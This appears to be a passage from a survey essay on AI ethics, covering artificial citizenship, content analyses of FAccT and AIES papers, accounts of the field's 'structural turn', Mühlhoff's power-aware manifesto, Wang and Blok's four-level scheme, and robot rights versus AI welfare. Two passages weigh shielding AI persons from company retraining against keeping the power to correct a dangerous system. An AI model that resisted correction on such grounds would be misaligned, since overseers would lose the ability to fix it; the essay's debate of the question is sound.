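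The town could give the original and all its copies a single vote. But copies that had spent ten years in different jobs might disagree, and each would have its own claim to be heard. Making new copies wait eighteen years to vote, as children do, would only delay the problem. The town could restrict copying, though that would limit something like the freedom to have children. Merging raises another problem, because two copies might vote separately and then become one. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave the solution open, and wonder whether human beings and artificial persons would share one constitution or live under separate ones, like two peoples with a treaty.

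### Should an AI system be a citizen?

Lechterman (2026), in *Recoding Democracy*, also defends the possibility of AI citizenship. Polity published the book on 26 November and says it examines what human and artificial citizens would owe each other. Lechterman starts from democracy, arguing that democratising AI means giving the people subject to AI systems fair opportunities for continuing public oversight. He prefers elected representatives with some help from AI to direct democracy run by AI. If being subject to a power gives someone a claim to oversee it, an artificial person subject to human laws would seem to have a claim to help make them.

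Someone can be a person under the law without being a citizen. A tourist, for example, has rights but cannot vote in the country she is visiting. Someone could accept most of *Artificial Persons* and give artificial persons legal protection, pay and a right to complain, but not the vote. That would be a reasonable first step, though a permanent class of workers without votes would be hard to defend in a democracy.

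Many people will still think that nothing can go well or badly for a being that feels nothing. If a fire broke out in a building that housed one non-sentient artificial person, with no backup, and a kennel full of dogs, many of us would save the dogs, and it is hard to call that unreasonable. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar make a strong case that sentience is unnecessary for cooperating on fair terms, but they do less to show that the ability to cooperate is the only basis for the highest moral standing. Rawls's definition already had trouble with human beings who will never have the two powers because of severe intellectual disability, though most people are sure that these human beings are our equals.

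The definition may also be too broad, because it could include companies. Pettit and others treat companies as agents with aims of their own, and a well-run company can revise its aims and follow principles even when breaking them would be more profitable. Yet few people want a company such as Anthropic to have a vote. One could answer that a company acts only through people who already have votes, but an AI system that a company trains and runs may depend on that company even more closely than the company depends on those people.

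That dependence raises the most serious political objection to artificial citizenship. If a company can retrain an artificial citizen overnight, it in effect controls that citizen's vote. In response to a similar worry, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that upbringing shapes human values too, and that people can revise what they learned. But parents cannot rewrite a grown child's convictions or make a million copies of her. In republican terms, the company would dominate its artificial citizens and, through their votes, everyone else. The obvious remedy is to forbid the company to alter them, but that would also stop it from correcting a system that turned out to be dangerous. Artificial citizens would therefore first have to be trustworthy enough to do without correction.

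Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that a dozen American states have considered bills since 2022 that would deny legal personhood to AI systems. They argue that if a system really were a person, such a law could not remove its claim to respect. They think we should first decide whether to create artificial persons at all. Companies currently have no obligation to consult the public before trying to create them.

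## How far AI ethics has changed

The arguments for public ownership, democratic control and artificial citizens come from fairly few writers, so their work alone can't show whether most people in AI ethics now think about power and institutions. Counts of published papers give a rough answer.

### What 526 conference papers discussed

*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) analysed 526 of the 535 papers published from 2018 to 2021 at the field's two leading conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society). The researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction and closing sections. They called a paper concrete if it dealt with an existing technology or a specific group of people, and abstract if it relied on thought experiments, universal principles or mathematics.

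They also recorded how much each paper discussed the unequal effects of algorithms. A "strong" paper made these its main subject, a "medium" one discussed them at length, and a "weak" one mentioned them in passing. An "agnostic" paper mentioned no effects on people. A fifth label, "inadequate", covered papers that the researchers thought naive or harmful to equality.

| Year | Papers analysed | Concrete | Agnostic |
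|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 97 | 41% | 61% |
| 2019 | 109 | 50% | 50% |
| 2020 | 140 | 50% | 34% |
| 2021 | 180 | 59% | 29% |

The share of strong and medium papers rose from 12% in 2018 to 37% in 2021, but most papers in 2021 still mentioned unequal effects only in passing or not at all. Over the four years, just 47 papers (9%) made unequal effects their main subject.

Almost all of the change happened at AIES, where the agnostic share fell from 70% to 34%. At FAccT, two of 16 papers were agnostic in 2018 and 18 of 81 in 2021, while the concrete share barely changed. The figures may therefore mostly show AIES becoming more like FAccT. The papers also rarely addressed economic position. Race appeared as a source of harm in 102 papers and gender in 89, but socioeconomic status in only eight and class in six.

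Many papers cited ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS risk scores, mostly to test a method for making such scores fairer. Few addressed why some communities are more likely to be treated as criminal, or what would help people after they leave prison.

Two people independently labelled 91% of the papers and agreed very closely, but consistent labels can still measure the wrong thing. A study that compared error rates by race could count as concrete and attentive to unequal effects even if it never discussed who controls the software. Lazar's essay on the Algorithmic City might count as abstract because it uses an imaginary example, Pre-Emptopolis. Birhane and colleagues admit that a paper on China's social credit system did not fit their scheme, although the subject has a lot to do with power.

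The label "inadequate" also depends on the reader's politics. One paper given that label modelled the effects of affirmative action in college admissions and stated that it did not try to correct historical injustice. Such a simplified model could still help someone design a better policy.

Later reviews addressed different questions, so we cannot use them to extend the table. *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness* (2025) found growing interest in equity up to 2022, but only 40 papers on it at FAccT, which had published about 150 papers in 2020 and 2021 alone. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reviewed 189 papers from a decade of research and found that their ideas of bias were narrow and centred on gender. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) sorted 1,570 papers by domain, demographic group and technology, categories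 that would not reveal an interest in power.

*Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) draws on interviews with 75 technologists, including developers and activists. Ethics work had gained some standing among them when it produced numbers or automated tools, but not when it drew on people's lived experience.

### Waves, lenses and kinds

Scholars also disagree about how to describe the change. On one account, AI ethics has come in three waves. Writers in the first wave worried about superintelligence and other technology that did not yet exist. Those in the second tried to repair existing systems one at a time, for example by correcting biased data. Those in the third made a "structural turn" and studied the social, economic and material structures around those systems. By analogy, engineers can make an electric car efficient, but how far it reduces emissions also depends on the power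 stations that charge it.

The order of the waves does not match the history very well. According to Public Seminar (2024), the earliest work asked whether computers could make ethical decisions, whether a machine could calculate what utilitarianism requires, and whether complex AI systems should have rights. Structural criticism is also old. In 1976, as Birhane and colleagues recall, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers had helped keep existing power in place. His main example was the automation of American banking, which he had helped develop.

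*An overview of AI ethics* (Groen, Sharon and Becker, 2026) describes three coexisting approaches. Some authors start from principles they consider universal. Others study "lived realities", meaning how people deal with AI in everyday life, and others study the power structures in which organisations develop it. Each approach makes some problems easier to see. For example, a researcher who spends a month with nurses may learn that they ignore a hospital's new software, which she could not have discovered from a list of principles or an analysis of the company that sells it.

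Ratti, in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, sorts the field by what people are trying to do:

- In "ethics and AI", they judge a system's outputs and purposes by outside standards, such as human rights.
- In "ethics in AI", they build such standards into the data and code.
- In "ethics of AI", they study how a system and the activities around it, such as medicine or teaching, change each other.

A lawyer can do the first task with little technical knowledge, while the second takes someone who can build AI systems and persuade managers to accept limits on them.

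The three accounts differ on where power fits. In the wave account, the study of power is the latest stage and a reaction to the one before. For Groen and colleagues, it is one of three lenses. Ratti classes one well-known argument about power as "ethics and AI", treating it as another outside standard for judging a system. Ratti leaves open whether the kinds of ethics compete, but leans towards a division of labour in which some people set the standards and others build them into systems.

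Groen and colleagues' description fits the evidence best. Attention to unequal effects grew, but technical work on fairness continued, and most overviews of the field still focus on principles. Even defenders of the wave account accept that the earlier waves continue, so they are describing a tendency.

### Advanced AI is no longer a distant subject

The wave account treats advanced AI as the speculative subject that ethicists left behind when they became practical. Birhane and colleagues warned that abstract questions, such as threats from superintelligence, could distract from harm to actual people. This was a reasonable worry when chatbots could barely hold a conversation. AI systems now complete long and difficult projects with little supervision. Superintelligence does not exist yet, but the people who wanted to prepare for it early now look sensible.

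The wave account also combines two distinctions that we should keep apart, one between present and future systems and one between isolated systems and the structures around them. Drago and Laine's argument that governments may stop needing their citizens' work is about the future, but it is as structural as Young's work. An engineer who adjusts a bail score works on a present system in isolation. So a person can take superintelligence seriously and still think the most important question is who will control it.

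### Mühlhoff's case for going further

*Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (Mühlhoff, 2025) argues that AI ethics is still far too individualist. Many harms are visible only across large numbers of people. For example, someone who looks at one person at a time can say that there is no gender pay gap, only women who each receive a competitive wage. Ethicists who ask whether a given product is good or bad make a similar mistake, because they take for granted that a company may build it. For Mühlhoff, the main question is whether we want to allow companies to make and use a technology that affects everybody.

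Mühlhoff proposes a two-step method. Ethicists should first criticise the ideas they start with, including the idea of AI itself, by asking how those ideas arose and whose interests they serve. Some critics stop there, but ethicists should then make judgements and support political proposals, above all for regulation.

Mühlhoff therefore criticizes much current work, arguing that researchers who measure the fairness of a company's product are doing the company's job for free. Mühlhoff also argues that "value alignment", which usually means making AI systems act on human values, should mean using regulation to make corporations act on them.

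This argument is strongest on who sets the agenda. When landlords hire an ethicist to make their scoring program fairer, the ethicist has already accepted that the program will exist. If nobody else asks whether it should exist, the landlords alone have decided the most important question.

The manifesto is weaker on the technology. Mühlhoff calls AI "a hype" and recommends thinking of it as a network of people, data and machines because this helps us to question power, not because it is truer. But a regulator has to know what a system can do, regardless of who profits from people's belief in its abilities. If a model can break into a bank's computers, the bank is in danger even if the model's maker boasts about it. And a company can obey a law requiring it to make its models safe only if somebody knows how to do so.

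### What the critics leave out

Suppose an engineer has to choose the score below which the landlords' program recommends rejecting an applicant. She learns from a structural analysis that apartments are scarce and landlords have too much power. This might be a good reason to resign or join a housing campaign. But if she stays, she still has to choose a score, and the analysis does not help her choose it.

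Technical work can also do a lot of good without wider reform, as the repair of the health-care algorithm showed. Mühlhoff could reply that hospitals would still spend less on Black patients. But a sick patient who gets a nurse because of better software has gained something important, and reformers can still work on the unequal spending.

Ratti adds that many critics fault one kind of AI ethics for failing to do the job of another. Critics often complain, for example, that principles such as justice are too vague to apply. Ratti answers that people weigh principles against one another, as they do the general terms of a constitution, rather than follow them as rules, and that each community then works out more exact standards.

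This is a good answer to the complaint about vagueness, but company principles do not bind a company the way a constitution binds a government. Courts can enforce a constitution, whereas Google could delete its list of principles. Ratti's defence also does not work against Mühlhoff, who understands what fairness researchers are trying to do and thinks they should be doing something else.

Individual rights still matter. The Uber drivers who won in Amsterdam did so by claiming their own rights, without having to wait for a reform of the gig economy. Mühlhoff mainly objects to treating ethics as solely an individual matter, and one can accept that objection while still defending individual rights. But the manifesto says very little about these rights.

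### Wang and Blok: four levels

In *Why putting artificial intelligence ethics into practice is not enough*, Wang and Blok try to keep both kinds of analysis. They borrow the philosopher Marilyn Frye's image of a birdcage. If we examine the wires one at a time, we cannot see why the bird doesn't fly around them. Engineers who check the data, the algorithm and the output separately can miss a structural problem in the same way.

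Wang and Blok divide problems into four levels and provide three questions for each. They apply the scheme to a recruiting tool that Amazon built and later abandoned. Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) recount in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* that the tool had learned from past applications in a male-dominated industry and marked down graduates of women's colleges. The questions below are adapted from Wang and Blok's.

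| Level | What it covers | A question about Amazon's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | One system's data, design and direct effects | Do the past applications come mostly from men? |
| Organisational | How a company balances profit with other duties | Who answers to a woman whom the tool wrongly rejects? |
| Socio-political | Existing inequalities and who benefits | Will the tool help to keep women out of the industry? |
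| Ontological | Basic assumptions about people and the world | Why assume that data can identify a good colleague? |

At the last level, they also ask whether a solution without AI would be better. This partly answers the objection about practical guidance, because an engineer can raise these questions while her company can still change the design or drop the project. The scheme can also bring out complaints that designers tend to dismiss as personal. Small farmers, for example, have said at meetings that they feel powerless and must adopt AI or fall behind. No single product causes that feeling, so the designer of any one product has no reason to address it.

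Wang and Blok intend the questions for workshops with developers, officials and the people affected, not as a checklist for developers. In the same paper, they warn that companies can use such meetings to get free advice or to look legitimate. A workshop that Amazon organised and could ignore would have this fault. The scheme also does not say which level should take priority when levels conflict, such as when a less biased tool would make a bad hiring practice easier to defend. It would probably work best if a regulator could demand written answers before a company used the tool.

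### Do robot rights distract from present harms?

Karthikeyan and Boudourides argue that AI ethics has a "blind spot" because ethicists give too much attention to whether machines might one day deserve rights and too little to people whom biased systems already harm. They compared research on the two subjects.

| | Robot rights and moral status | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
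| Research grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
| Policy documents | 136 | 902 |
| Grants per 100 publications | 14 | 43 |
| Policy documents per 100 publications | 1.4 | 10 |

Karthikeyan and Boudourides see a mismatch because scholars write about both subjects equally often, while funders and officials treat them very differently. But the figures suggest that funders and officials already put present harms first. It is also hard to see what result would have counted against the blind spot, since fewer grants for work on bias would have seemed even stronger evidence for it. Karthikeyan and Boudourides acknowledge that they have not shown that one subject takes attention from the other.

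Their remaining argument is that people should take priority, because we know they are being harmed now and do not know whether any machine ever will be. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) defends a similar default. On this view, humanlike behaviour does not show that a system is conscious, and anyone who believes that AI systems suffer has to provide the evidence. Until someone does, people need not worry about hurting them on grounds of consciousness alone. Limited protections might still be justified for people's sake, since someone who enjoys damaging humanlike machines may become crueller.

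*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long et al., 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or capable of robust agency in the near future. It makes the modest recommendation that companies first acknowledge the issue and begin to assess their systems for signs of either. Xiao (2026) describes the wider task as limiting possible harm to AI without granting it rights at the expense of human needs. Assessing a model would cost far less than building it, so a company that can afford the model can pay for the assessment without cutting its work on bias. The conflict between AI welfare and human needs would become serious if protecting a machine that might feel nothing required people to give up something important, such as the power to correct a dangerous system.

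Mühlhoff objects, on more political grounds, that treating AI systems as possible moral patients helps maintain the power behind the current enthusiasm for AI. It may sometimes do so, for example if a company blamed its model for a decision its managers made. But a company with duties to its models could not copy, sell or delete them as it pleased. Companies would therefore have a strong financial reason to deny that their models had any moral standing, which is one more reason not to leave the question to them.
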